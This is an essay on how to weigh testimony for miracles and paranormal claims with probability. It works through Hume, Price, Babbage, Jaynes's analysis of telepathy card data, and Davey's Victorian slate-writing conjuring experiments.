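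Earman's more damaging criticism concerns the prior probability. Hume held that uniform experience gives "a direct and full proof" against a miracle. If that means the prior is zero, no testimony could ever raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Hume discussed an Indian prince who had never known cold weather and refused to believe in frost. He thought the prince reasoned justly, but that very strong testimony could have changed his mind. That would have been impossible if experience had made the prince certain that water never hardens. In Earman's modern example, physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and never confirmed that one decayed, but they still pay for experiments to look for decay, which would be senseless if they gave it zero probability.

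The prior probability of a claim has to be above zero, however much past experience counts against it. Suppose an object of unknown shape has landed on the same face on every one of a million throws. A rule usually credited to Laplace gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 that it will do so again, which leaves about one chance in a million that it won't.

### The newspaper and the lottery

Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, thought Hume had overlooked the obvious fact that we constantly accept very improbable things on slight testimony. In a 1767 dissertation, which Earman reprints, he imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon stories, such as a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. It would be absurd to reject all nine because such events are rarer than newspaper mistakes, since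 about six of the stories will be true. Price then made the same point about lotteries, where any particular result is almost infinitely improbable beforehand, but we believe whoever reports it.

We can combine the two examples. Price's newspaper, which is wrong one time in three, reports that ticket 17,204 has won a lottery with 50,000 tickets. The prior probability that this ticket would win was one in 50,000. Should we believe the report?

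In 150,000 such draws, ticket 17,204 wins about three times, and the newspaper reports two of those wins correctly. It also prints a wrong number about 50,000 times. But each draw has 49,999 possible wrong numbers, so if they are all equally likely to be printed, the newspaper will wrongly print 17,204 about once. Of the three reports that name this ticket, two are true. The report is exactly as reliable as the newspaper, and it would be just as reliable if the lottery had five million tickets.

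Hume's maxim holds in this example if we apply it properly. We should compare the prior of one in 50,000 with the probability that the newspaper would name *this ticket* if another had won, which is about one in 150,000. Price took Hume to be using the newspaper's general error rate of one in three. With that figure, we would have to disbelieve every lottery result we read.

Suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones. A witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten reports that the white ball was drawn. In 10,000 draws, the white ball comes out about ten times, and the witness correctly reports nine of them. A black ball comes out about 9,990 times, and the witness calls 999 of them white. Only nine of the 1,008 reports of a white ball, or one in 112, are true. We should believe the newspaper and not the witness, even though the witness is more reliable and the lottery result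 is more improbable. The newspaper's false reports are spread over tens of thousands of numbers, whereas every mistake about a black ball produces a report of a white one.

Price himself got a case like this wrong. He claimed that if a witness's senses err one time in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 that a report of a black ball is true, whether the heap contains 33 black balls in a hundred or only one. If the witness is equally likely to mistake either colour, the odds are 1 to 11 when only one ball in a hundred is black. Price could reply that he meant a witness whose reports *of black balls from that heap* had proved true nine times in ten. His conclusion would then follow immediately, but we would need a record of those reports. Likewise, we can't use a newspaper's record on lightning and triplets as its record on people returning from the dead.

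Earman thinks the details determine which case a miracle is more like, and gives the example of someone who seems to walk across a lake. If nobody walked on the water, the witness might have been looking at an empty lake, or at a man hanging by fine wires from a balloon. The answer depends on how often such a scene, or the witness's own motives, would produce this particular report. Hume gave reasons to expect false reports to be especially common when the subject is a wonder. People enjoy being astonished and astonishing others, and a believer may lie for a holy cause. He compared this to country gossip, in which two young people of similar rank need only meet twice for the whole neighbourhood to say they are marrying.

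Price knew that a reporter's motives could undermine his argument. Suppose some friends have bet that a certain ticket will be drawn first, and a man who knows of the bet reports that it was. Price wrote that they would doubt him but would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet, because only the draw could have led the stranger to that number. In the newspaper example, suppose the editor holds ticket 17,204 and names it in every false report. Over the 150,000 draws, the newspaper would then print two true reports of that ticket and about 50,000 false ones.

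### When making a claim is evidence for it

The economist Robin Hanson revived this line of thought in his 2007 paper "When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?", which LessWrong's *Extraordinary evidence* lists. He argued that an extraordinary claim is often strong evidence for itself, because people seldom make one without good reason to think it true.

Suppose a colleague tells you that lightning killed her cousin's horse last Tuesday, and that the prior probability of this was one in 100 million. The chance that she would mention it to you might be one in ten if it had happened, and the chance that she would invent this story about this horse and this day might be one in 100 billion if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then ten billion, which brings the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of her claim. Her word is enough evidence, and you don't need a veterinary report.

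Suppose she also tells you that she can bend spoons by thought. This raises the odds too, since someone who could do it would be more likely to say so than someone who could not. But many people have made much the same claim. If one person in 10,000 would make it falsely, the likelihood ratio is at most 10,000, which would raise a prior of one in a billion only to about one in 100,000.

Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about when to invoke the maxim about extraordinary claims. According to Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, Yudkowsky would use it whenever a claim has a very low prior, while Hanson would use it whenever people too easily claim more than their evidence justifies. In the notation above, Yudkowsky focused on P(M) and Hanson on P(R | not M). Each was partly right, because both terms affect the odds.

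Hanson modelled someone who receives a noisy signal of how severe the next disaster will be. This person gains by being accurate, but also gains attention by predicting something worse. Listeners should mark the prediction down to allow for the attention-seeking, and again because severe disasters are rarer than mild ones. On a logarithmic scale of severity, the total reduction is the same for a shocking prediction as for a modest one. This result relies on Hanson's assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes an error large enough to turn a minor flood into a global catastrophe even rarer than the catastrophe. If there is also a small fixed chance that the person made everything up, the result fails for large enough claims, because an invented warning becomes more likely than a true one. A claim is therefore good evidence for itself as long as false claims of that kind are rarer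 than true ones. This holds for claims about lightning and lottery numbers, but nobody has shown it for spoon bending.

### Adding witnesses

Several witnesses may be able to overcome a very low prior even if one cannot. Babbage argued this in an 1838 edition of his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*. He imagined unconnected witnesses who are each right 99 times in 100. Two of them would agree on a mistake once in 10,000 times, and six would do so once in a trillion. That is five times less probable than a return from the dead, which he put at one in 200 billion, so the testimony of six such witnesses would meet Hume's condition.

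Bayes' rule gives almost the same answer. Each witness multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.01, or 99. Six witnesses multiply them by about 940 billion, which raises the odds from one in 200 billion to 4.7 to 1 in favour.

Babbage also calculated how many less reliable witnesses, who tell ten truths for every falsehood, it would take to establish a resurrection if a trillion people had died and none had returned. On a harsh reading of Hume, the chance that the witnesses are wrong, after all the testimony, must be smaller than the chance of the miracle was before any of it, and this takes twenty-five witnesses. If the resurrection only has to be more probable than not, thirteen are enough by his formula. He concluded that some finite number would be enough on any of these readings.

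Earman shows that the witnesses only have to be more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it didn't. They needn't be right more often than wrong. Suppose each would report a real miracle with probability 0.9, but would also report one with probability 0.6 when nothing had happened. Each witness multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but 65 of them would be enough to overcome odds of one in 200 billion.

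It is hard to believe that 65 people this unreliable could establish a resurrection, because the calculation assumes they are independent. Here, independence means that once we know whether the event happened, we learn nothing more from one witness's report about what the next will say. Witnesses are not independent if they read the same newspaper, talked to each other on the way home or watched from the same row of seats.

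Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that something would mislead every witness in the same way. Then, if the event did not happen, the probability that they all report it is at least one in 1,000, however many there are, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1,000. Two of Babbage's reliable witnesses already bring it to about 890, and hundreds more would add very little. His six witnesses would no longer make the resurrection probable. Its probability would be less than one in 200 million. Six physicists watching Geller's spoon from the same side of a table would have this problem, because whatever fooled one would probably fool the rest.

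Babbage set collusion aside because nobody had yet collected enough facts to calculate it. Earman uses the same gap to explain his own disbelief in alien abductions. Many people who report them draw similar pictures of their captors, but he attributes this to films and television. He writes that hundreds of millions of such reports would not convince him, though pieces of a flying saucer might.

Independence also helps explain why Hume treated two hypothetical reports differently. He would believe in eight days of darkness over the whole earth in 1600 if authors in every language and travellers from every country agreed about it. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died, returned after a month and ruled for three more years, even if her doctors, the court and Parliament all proclaimed it. He said he would sooner suspect the "knavery and folly" of mankind. Earman finds this stubborn,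 and Hume did go too far in saying that the resurrection could not possibly be real. Still, a royal court could agree on a lie far more easily than authors in every language could.

### Why excluding chance is not enough

The same reasoning applies to experiments. Researchers often report how improbable their data would be if only chance were at work. But the data have at least three possible explanations: the new phenomenon is real, deception or error produced the data, or they arose by chance alone.

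Let *h* be the prior probability of the phenomenon and *t* the prior probability of a deception or error that would yield such data. The probability that only chance is operating is then 1 − *h* − *t*. Suppose that the phenomenon and the deception predict the data equally well, each giving them probability *a*, and that chance gives them a much smaller probability *e*. After the data come in, the three possibilities stand in the proportions

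phenomenon : deception or error : chance = *ha* : *ta* : (1 − *h* − *t*)*e*

The odds of the phenomenon against deception or error are *ha*/*ta*. The *a* cancels, leaving *h*/*t*, the same odds as before the experiment. Since *e* does not appear in these odds, they are the same whether the data had one chance in a hundred of arising by luck or one in a trillion.

Suppose *h* is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and *t* is one in a thousand (10⁻³). The table below gives the probability of each possibility as the data become harder to explain by chance. The left column is the likelihood ratio *a*/*e*.

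| Ratio against chance | Chance | Deception or error | Phenomenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | almost 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The data at first raise the phenomenon's probability about a thousandfold, from one in a million to nearly one in a thousand, as they rule out chance. The probability then levels off at *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is one in 1,001. If a claimant responds to doubters by running another million trials in the same way, the new trials only add evidence against chance, which the doubters have already rejected.

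Now suppose that the laboratory had used controls strict enough to cut *t* to 10⁻⁸. The odds *h*/*t* would be 100 to 1 in favour of the phenomenon, and with chance excluded its probability would be 99 per cent. The prior for the phenomenon would still be one in a million, and the data would not have to be more striking than before. The odds would change only because the controls had made the ordinary explanations even less probable than the extraordinary one.

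Such a reduction is difficult because *t* is the sum of the probabilities of many alternatives. Suppose there are 100 different deceptions and errors, each with a probability of one in 100,000. If the experimenters rule out 99 of them, the last one is still ten times as probable as the phenomenon. To bring *t* down to 10⁻⁸, they would also have to make that one a thousand times less probable. The sum also has to include unknown alternatives, and it is not obvious how anyone could know that these add up to less than one in 100 million.

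The odds can also change if one explanation predicts the data better than the other, in which case we multiply *h*/*t* by their likelihood ratio. A piece of a flying saucer, made of an alloy that nobody on earth can produce, would be much stronger evidence than another thousand stories because a liar could not easily supply it. To change a doubter's mind, claimants therefore need either better controls or a result that deception would be unlikely to produce.

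### Mrs Stewart's cards

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this argument to card-guessing data in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of chapter 5 of his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman had published the data in 1954. Gloria Stewart had tried to identify cards by telepathy, with a one in five chance of guessing each correctly. In 37,100 trials, she should have got about 7,420 right by luck, with a standard deviation of 77. She got 9,410 right, or 25.4 per cent.

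Her score is 25.8 standard deviations above what chance predicts. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if she has a 25.4 per cent chance of success on each card than if her results are pure chance. Jaynes warned that the bell-curve approximation most people would use here makes this ratio more than 100 million times too large, because it is unreliable so far from the average. If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, almost any prior would leave telepathy practically certain.

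But Jaynes could think of many others. Someone might have made mistakes in keeping the records. Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror for her own amusement without the experimenters noticing. They might have left out the days when she did badly, or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the innocent ones, and thought perhaps a hundred such explanations were worth considering. He judged each more probable beforehand than telepathy, and nothing in the report ruled any of them out.

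The data therefore led Jaynes to believe that there had been deception. They raised the probability of telepathy by the same factor as that of deception, but telepathy started so low that it was still negligible afterwards. Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at 10⁻¹⁰. If his total prior for deception had been one in 1,000, a figure he didn't give, the data would have raised telepathy to about one in ten million and deception to near certainty. A more modest score might have left him thinking that Mrs Stewart had been lucky, but this one made luck so improbable that he suspected the experimenters instead.

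Critics later accused Soal, who ran the tests, of fraud. Jaynes's calculation doesn't depend on whether they were right, but it does assume that deception would produce the data about as easily as telepathy would. A cheat with a mirror might be expected to score far higher than 25 per cent, but one who wanted to be believed might have held back, and telepathy doesn't predict 25 per cent in particular either. Even if the score were a hundred times more probable under telepathy, a prior ratio of one to ten million would rise only to one to 100,000.

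Jaynes recognised the uncomfortable consequence that people who reason correctly can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth. This happened to him after he and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for analysing nuclear magnetic resonance signals and found that it improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes wrote that their colleagues would have accepted a claim of 50 per cent improvement at once. Instead, they found it easier to believe that the two men were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves. In terms of the derivation, they reduced *t* instead of adding more impressive results.

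### Whose prior probabilities?

These calculations depend on prior probabilities that somebody has to choose. If Jaynes can give telepathy a prior of one in ten billion, a believer can give it one in a thousand, and the mathematics may seem to just make their opinions look rigorous.

If chance is the only alternative to telepathy, the choice of prior hardly matters. Mrs Stewart's data would convince both men, bringing Jaynes's odds to about 10¹²⁶ to 1 in favour of telepathy and the believer's to about 10¹³³ to 1. But the data do not change *h*/*t*, the odds of deception against telepathy, so another 37,100 cards would not bring the two men closer on that question. If both put the prior probability of deception at one in 1,000, the believer finishes at even odds between telepathy and deception, and Jaynes at ten million to one in favour of deception.

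People can at least check whether the prior odds they state match what they believe. Jaynes used the statistician I. J. Good's method of imagining results and asking how one would react to them. Suppose someone tries to name random digits from 0 to 9, and you know that perfect telepathy and chance are the only possible explanations. Each correct answer multiplies the odds on telepathy by ten. If you would need ten correct answers in a row before you were undecided, your prior odds were one to ten billion, whatever odds you had stated. Someone who claims to have an open mind but would still dismiss telepathy after eight correct answers in a row gave it prior odds of less than one to 100 million.

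We can also estimate *t* from records of how often similar reports have turned out to be mistaken. But as Earman notes, we then have to decide which reports count as similar. Religious enthusiasts in general may often be deceived about miracles, but the rate could be much lower among believers who think faith doesn't need miracles and are determined to keep false ones out of the record. We have no comparable record for *h*, because no case of telepathy is generally agreed to be confirmed.

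Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, argue that priors should come from shared background knowledge, and in practice from agreement among the relevant experts, rather than from individuals. They imagine a ufologist who has heard so many reports of UFOs that he now expects any unexplained sighting to be an alien craft. His beliefs may be consistent, which is all that a purely subjective theory of probability requires. Most astronomers, however, think that life elsewhere is plausible but that visits to Earth are extremely improbable.

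The ufologist will answer that he is an expert too. Pigliucci and Boudry say that the experts who count are those whom other scientists already accept. This is a sensible rule for a newspaper editor or a judge who has to rely on somebody, but it lets established scientists decide who may disagree with them, and they have sometimes been wrong. Jaynes recalled that in Laplace's youth educated people dismissed stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803, which left fragments for scientists to study. Pigliucci and Boudry allow for such mistakes by holding that a low prior never justifies rejecting a claim automatically, unless the claim contradicts itself and its prior is exactly zero.

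People who cannot agree on a prior can still work out what evidence would satisfy each of them. For Jaynes, with *h* at 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of deception or error would have to fall to 10⁻¹² before the odds were 100 to 1 in favor of telepathy. No single laboratory could plausibly guarantee that. But if four laboratories each had one chance in 1,000 of going wrong in a way that would produce the result, and their faults were independent, the probability of all four going wrong would be 10⁻¹². If there were even one chance in a million that they shared a fault, such as the same faulty card-shuffling program, the odds would be about 10,000 to 1 against telepathy.

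## What does the comparison with a magic trick argue?

Claimants often point out that nobody has been able to explain what they saw. A magician's audience could say the same every night. You sign a card, and ten minutes later the magician cuts it out of a lemon. You have no idea how it got there, but you go home without believing in magic. Sceptics argue that we should respond to an unexplained spoon or séance in the same way, for these reasons:

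1. Most spectators cannot work out the method of a good trick.
2. If a performance is a trick, we should therefore expect most spectators to be unable to explain it.
3. If a performance is real magic, we should also expect them to find no method, since there is none.
4. An observation that we should expect almost equally in both cases is hardly evidence for either.
5. A spectator's failure to explain a performance is therefore hardly evidence of magic.

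Suppose 90 per cent of spectators fail to find the method of an ordinary trick. If the performance is magic, the probability of failing cannot be more than 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Someone who put the odds of magic at one to a million before the show should put them at no more than about 1.1 to a million afterwards.

A larger audience adds less evidence than its size suggests, because the spectators all watch the same trick and their failures to find the method are not independent. If a hundred spectators failed independently, their failures would multiply the odds by up to 38,000. But if one trick in five fools an entire audience, the likelihood ratio from everybody's failure is at most 5. An expert's failure can count for more. If a specialist finds the method of nine tricks in ten, the likelihood ratio when he fails is up to 10.

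A trick remains the better explanation only because it was far more probable than magic beforehand. The audience's bafflement favours magic very slightly, because the ratio is above 1, but it leaves those odds almost unchanged. The argument does not show that the performance was a trick.

The argument also does not refute a witness who reports conditions in which no trick could have worked. If a trick would almost never produce what the witness describes, the likelihood ratio could be very large. Victorian spiritualists, who believed that the dead communicate with the living, said they had evidence of this kind.

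### Davey learns to write on slates

Much of it came from slate-writing. A sitter and a medium held a school slate, with a crumb of pencil on it, against the underside of a table. After a while they heard scratching, and when they took the slate out they found a message on it. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, wrote of spiritualist phenomena in general that sceptical investigators had "either retired baffled, or become converts".

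In June 1884, S. J. Davey sat with William Eglinton, a professional medium, and could think of no explanation except spirits. That September he experimented alone with two slates, which he believed he had examined thoroughly, and found the word "Beware" across one of them. He took the first train to London to show a friend. It later turned out that some of his friends had tampered with the slate as a hoax.

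Another friend told Davey that he had seen Eglinton imitating the sound of writing. Davey bought some conjuring secrets and began to practise. He noticed that people who watched him confidently described the precautions they had taken, and that nearly all these descriptions were wrong. He gradually concluded that his own reports about Eglinton were no better.

In September 1886 the editor of the spiritualist paper *Light* wrote that it would be "time enough to talk of mal-observation" when a conjuror could get an inexperienced witness to write reports like Davey's own. This put the burden of proof on the doubters. Over the following months Davey met the editor's condition, with help from Richard Hodgson, an investigator for the Society for Psychical Research.

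Hodgson looked for educated sitters who did not know for certain that Davey was a conjuror. Davey, who often called himself David Clifford, told sitters to guard against trickery and left them to decide what caused the writing. He asked them for a written report as soon as possible, and usually waited until he had received it before admitting that it was all conjuring. Hodgson attended some sittings as an ordinary guest and watched Davey's movements at the critical moments, so he could compare the reports with what had happened.

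In 1887 the Society published detailed reports of sixteen sittings, with notes on the mistakes in them, and short statements from six other people. Davey left out six reports. Three came from Hodgson and Eleanor Sidgwick, another of the Society's investigators, who both knew he was a conjuror. Two other writers asked him not to print theirs, and a third would agree only if his account was correct.

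The sitters described how Davey had apparently produced the date of a coin inside a sealed envelope, quotations from books they had picked at random, and a word between two slates that a sitter had screwed, tied and sealed together. John Rait, who brought his own slates, called trickery "utterly impossible". Another sitter suggested a powerful magnetic force. Hodgson remarked that none of them had seen Davey writing.

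### How a report can rule out what really happened

Suppose a sitter writes that he carefully examined a slate just before a message appeared on it. Hodgson listed four ways in which an honest sitter could be wrong:

- *Interpolation*: he never examined the slate, but later came to remember doing so.
- *Substitution*: he glanced at one side and remembers a thorough examination of both.
- *Transposition*: he did examine it thoroughly, but at another point in the sitting.
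- *Omission*: he examined it when he says he did, but has forgotten that the pencil then fell off and the medium took the slate to replace it.

Austin Podmore, one of Davey's sitters, believed he had watched two slates attentively for several minutes. His brother Frank, who already knew the method, told him he had been distracted for two or three of those minutes. Austin replied that he could "only believe it on his word". Rait and another sitter, Hartnall Limmer, both took notes during the same sitting. Rait wrote that one message appeared on a slate he was holding under the table, while Limmer wrote that it appeared between two slates on top of the table. They also disagreed about whether the message appeared before or after an experiment with a tumbler.

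At another sitting, three men chose a page and a line of a book by taking pieces of chalk from a box. Mr Pinnock took eleven, Mr Manville six and Mr Venner three. Someone then divided Venner's pieces between the other two, making twelve for the page and eight for the line, and Davey produced words from page 12, line 8. Hodgson (1893) suggested in *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace* that Davey had put exactly twenty pieces in the box, let Venner take whatever remained, and divided those himself. As long as Pinnock took no more than twelve and Manville no more than eight, Davey could always bring their totals to twelve and eight. Venner wrote that Davey divided the chalks, but Manville wrote that he and Pinnock had done it, so anyone who relied on Manville's report would have to reject Hodgson's explanation.

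Spectators are most likely to overlook or forget the crucial action in a trick, because the conjuror tries to make it look trivial. Hodgson had seen this in India, where a juggler made coins jump about on the ground. An army officer offered a coin of his own, and it jumped too. At dinner that evening, the officer insisted that he had put the coin on the ground himself. His wife thought the juggler had taken it from him, and she was right. Hodgson, who knew the method, had watched the juggler lean forward and take the coin from the stooping officer's fingers. The trick would have failed if the officer had laid the coin down himself, so his account ruled out the method that the juggler had used.

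This affects the likelihood ratio of a witness's report that the conditions made a trick impossible. The ratio depends on how often people who have watched a trick *report* such conditions, not on the probability that a trick would work in them, which may be close to zero. If one in five people who have watched a trick makes such a report, the likelihood ratio is at most 5. Davey's sittings do not give a reliable rate, but enough of his sitters wrote such reports to show that the rate was not tiny.

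Bad reporting only partly explains why sitters failed to find the method. One sitter, whom Davey called Dr Q., knew he was watching a conjuror and wrote a report that Davey thought remarkably good. Dr Q. screwed and tied two slates together, held them out behind his back, asked for the word "commandment" and looked at his watch. Davey returned the slates in about half a minute. The screws and seals looked undisturbed, and the word was inside, near the edge.

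Even professional conjurors failed to explain slate-writing. One who exposed spiritualist frauds in his own show signed a statement that he could not see how trickery could explain Davey's writing. Harry Kellar, an American stage magician, had said much the same about Eglinton in 1882. Kellar later studied slate-writing and claimed he could copy any medium's performance after seeing it three times, but spiritualists kept quoting his earlier opinion. A conjuror's failure to find a trick would give a likelihood ratio of 10 only if he specialised in that particular kind of trick.

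Davey also explained that a medium who thought a sitter might detect the trick could let nothing happen. The medium could also give a few blank sittings to people unlikely to detect it, so that the failures would not look suspicious. The sitters best able to find the method would then seldom see the trick performed, which makes it even less surprising that nobody had explained it.

### Wallace's nine differences

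Wallace thought Davey was more than a conjuror. According to Hodgson, a letter from Wallace that the Society printed in March 1891 showed that he believed Davey was a medium. That August, Wallace wrote privately that he would continue to think Davey a "(partial) imposter" until someone made all his methods public. He apparently meant that Davey had passed off some genuine spirit phenomena as tricks. Davey could not answer because he had died of typhoid in December 1890, aged 27 (Wiseman, 2011, *Is believing seeing?*).

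In 1892 Hodgson published many of Davey's methods. In *The Late Mr. S. J. Davey's Experiments*, a letter printed the following March, Wallace (1893) accepted that Davey had been "a very clever conjurer" but still thought he probably had some power as a medium too. Wallace then listed nine differences between Davey's sittings and his own with professional mediums.

| | Davey's sittings, according to Wallace | Wallace's own sittings |
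|---|---|---|
| 1 | He sometimes asked visitors to bring three slates, which made it easier to switch one. | Nobody asked him to bring slates. |
| 2 | He usually left the room, often more than once. | The medium never left. |
| 3 | Many tricks needed a slate under the table. | This happened only at his first sitting. |
| 4 | He kept a duster and blotting paper on the table, which helped him hide slates. | There was only a small sponge. |
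| 5 | He made sitters wait until their attention relaxed. | He never waited more than ten minutes. |
| 6 | Visitors sometimes spent an hour in the room beforehand, while he took some of their slates away and wrote on them. | Wallace gave no direct comparison. |
| 7 | He mixed in other tricks, or involved several sitters at once. | Nothing of this kind happened. |
| 8 | He asked sitters to change places. | Nobody changed places. |
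| 9 | Everyone sat at the table, apart from people who knew the secret. | Friends sometimes watched from one to three yards away. |

If Wallace's memory was accurate, some of Davey's methods could not explain what he had seen. Hodgson replied that this did not matter, because other methods existed and conjurors would invent more. He thought the important question was what kinds of mistakes to expect in Wallace's own reports. Only Wallace's recollection supported the claims that the medium had never left the room and that nobody had changed places, and Davey's sitters had misdescribed both points. A sitter called Mrs Y. was "perfectly confident" that her hand had never left the slates and that she had never lost sight of them, but she was wrong. Wallace was just as sure that nobody could have switched the slates at one of his sittings, and Hodgson asked why anyone should trust Wallace's statement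 and reject hers.

Hodgson also doubted that watching from a distance was an advantage. At a sitting with a medium named Mrs Gillett, he noticed almost nothing from three yards away, but he saw all her main trick movements when he sat at the table.

One passage in Wallace's letter supports Hodgson better than anything Hodgson wrote. Davey also staged séances at which ghosts appeared. Wiseman explains that Davey hid his equipment in a cupboard and invited his guests to search the room. When someone was about to open the cupboard, he asked them to search him instead. After Davey put out the lights, a friend named Munro crept in and played the ghosts, using a mask, muslin and luminous paint. Wallace admitted that the sitters had described the locking and sealing of the door so inaccurately that he had supposed the phenomena were genuine. His inference was reasonable, since a door secured as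 they described would have kept Munro out, but it relied on their inaccurate reports.

Publishing every method, as Wallace wanted, would have given him a better check on whether Davey was only a conjuror. It could not have shown what Eglinton did, and there was no way to know that the list of possible methods was complete. C. C. Massey, a defender of the mediums, had reported writing on one of two slates that he and Eglinton were holding together. In 1884 he could think of only three ordinary explanations, including a switched slate and invisible writing brought out by heat. Two years later he had thought of another, a loose sheet of slate that could drop from one frame into the other, but he believed he could exclude it because he had taken the slate home. Hodgson then suggested that the *other* slate might have had a false flap covering a message already there. Massey had been as certain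 that the writing was genuine as that he was writing his own report, but he had overlooked at least two other possible explanations.

Wallace's better complaint was that Davey refused to perform for spiritualists who had seen many mediums. Hodgson thought such people would be easier to fool, because outsiders had caught mediums whom believers trusted. He may have been right, but a few sittings would have tested this. Harte (1896), in *Remarks Concerning Mr. Davey*, repeated the complaint in a newspaper and wrongly added that Davey performed only in his own house, where he could prepare everything. Davey had also performed in a friend's rooms in London and at the home of at least one couple who sat with him.

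### Telling the reports apart

In July 1887 Eleanor Sidgwick proposed a comparison that did not require anyone to know the methods. She imagined a believer who had read none of the reports on Davey or Eglinton receiving them shuffled together, with nothing to show which man each one described. She asked how he would separate the genuine phenomena from the conjuring. Hodgson wrote in 1893 that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer.

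If believers could sort the reports no better than chance, what the reports described would be about as probable with a conjuror as with a medium, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Success would have been harder to interpret, because Davey was an amateur with a few years' practice, and a reader might have recognised his reports merely because his tricks were less polished than Eglinton's.

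A failure to sort them would not have settled the dispute either, because both men might have been conjurors or both might have been mediums. Wallace had already reasoned in the second way in the 1870s, when he watched a stage show by a conjuror called Dr Lynn and challenged anyone who thought it was all juggling to say how it differed from the phenomena of mediums. Hodgson deliberately turned the same challenge against the spiritualists.

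Choosing between these possibilities requires evidence from outside the reports. Davey said that he was conjuring, and Hodgson had watched him do it. There was also evidence that Eglinton cheated. B. J. Padshah, an Indian sitter, had sent Eglinton some lines in Gujarati without telling the friend who was to attend the séance. The same lines appeared on the slate, apparently in Padshah's handwriting. Wallace could still say that Davey had been a medium who pretended to be a conjuror. But if he could say this about any conjuror who successfully imitated a medium, no imitation could count against the mediums.

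Hodgson called the existing testimony for slate-writing worthless because it depended on sitters watching continuously and remembering correctly. A genuine medium could still have offered evidence that didn't depend on either. Sidgwick had pointed out that some experiments with Eglinton were designed to produce such evidence, and that all of them had failed. If writing had appeared inside a sealed box that Eglinton had never been near, it would not have mattered whether a sitter had looked away for a moment.

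### The rope trick that nobody performed

In *Religious Miracles versus Magic Tricks*, Nenu (2024) uses the comparison to support Hume's argument about miracles. He imagines twins who watch performances that look exactly the same, but one twin watches a trickster and the other watches somebody with supernatural powers. The twins have the same experience and give similar testimony, although the trickster has deceived one of them. As with Sidgwick's unlabelled reports, we cannot tell from the testimony alone which twin saw the supernatural performance.

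Nenu also accuses many religious believers of inconsistency. In 2011 the British magician Dynamo appeared to walk on the River Thames in front of a crowd and cameras. People who see such a performance ask how he did it, even if they accept much older and weaker testimony that Jesus walked on water. A believer could answer that Dynamo is a professional magician, which is a good reason to suspect a trick. Nenu replies that audiences centuries ago often did not know that conjurors used tricks, and took what they saw to be real. He overstates this by saying that the people executed as witches were only street magicians. His general point is sound, but it does not settle how much the setting matters to the comparison.

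His main example is the Indian rope trick. In the classic version, a performer standing outdoors in daylight, surrounded by spectators, makes a rope rise into the air, and a boy climbs to the top and vanishes. The story spread from an article that John Elbert Wilkie invented for a Chicago newspaper to gain publicity. Wilkie soon admitted the hoax, but the story kept spreading through Europe and the United States. According to Nenu, nobody ever performed the trick, yet several people sincerely said they had seen it. One of them, S. T. Burchett, published his account in the journal of the Society for Psychical Research, and later investigation showed that his memory was wrong. Peter Lamont and Richard Wiseman collected the eyewitness accounts and found that the descriptions became more impressive over time.

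Magicians who tried to work out a method were looking for a way to do something nobody had done. They were in the same position as anyone who tried to explain how the Indian juggler moved a coin he had never touched. So any estimate of how often false reports arise has to include reports of performances that never took place.

Nenu says that spectators exaggerate to impress people who were not there, and that they may describe a trick as harder to explain than it was because they are embarrassed that they could not find the method. Memory errors can also exaggerate a trick without any such motive. The magician Wayne Houchin says that people often congratulate him on a gruesome needle trick he has never performed, because they have combined two tricks from different parts of his show. Later experiments on audiences have studied such errors more systematically.

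The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa objects to using psychology to dismiss stories of miracles. Hume compared these stories to gossip about engagements, and Nagasawa replies that such gossip should make us cautious about rumours, not doubtful that people marry. He is right, but we have a great deal of other evidence that people marry. His objection would be much weaker if we had only the rumours.

### Could this reasoning dismiss anything?

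*The Magician*, an allegory on the forum LessWrong, describes a fictional religion that worships the American street magician David Blaine. As a sceptic explains more and more of Blaine's tricks, a believer gives those up but insists that the most magnificent ones are real, such as a card that rises from the pack in a spectator's hands. The sceptic calls this "Magic of the Gaps", because the believer credits magic with whatever nobody has explained yet. The believer accuses the sceptic of "Reductionism of the Gaps", because he assumes that every unexplained performance must still be a trick, and asks what Blaine would have to do to make him admit that magic exists.

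If the sceptic could not say what would persuade him, his view would be immune to evidence. He answers that he would be persuaded if Blaine teleported a book into every home, or spoke a well-known sceptic's thoughts aloud as he had them, under controlled conditions. Conjurors can often make a card rise, but it is hard to see how they could put a book in every home at once, even if an audience found both equally baffling. If a trick would produce a result only one time in a billion, the likelihood ratio could be as high as a billion, and the magic-trick argument gives no reason to ignore such a result. But the sceptic must say beforehand what would persuade him, because afterwards it is easy to decide that a trick could have produced that result too.

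A reader commenting online points out that Blaine really does have magical powers in the cartoon episode that inspired the allegory. The sceptic's reasoning would have led him to the wrong conclusion there, at least until Blaine agreed to a better test.

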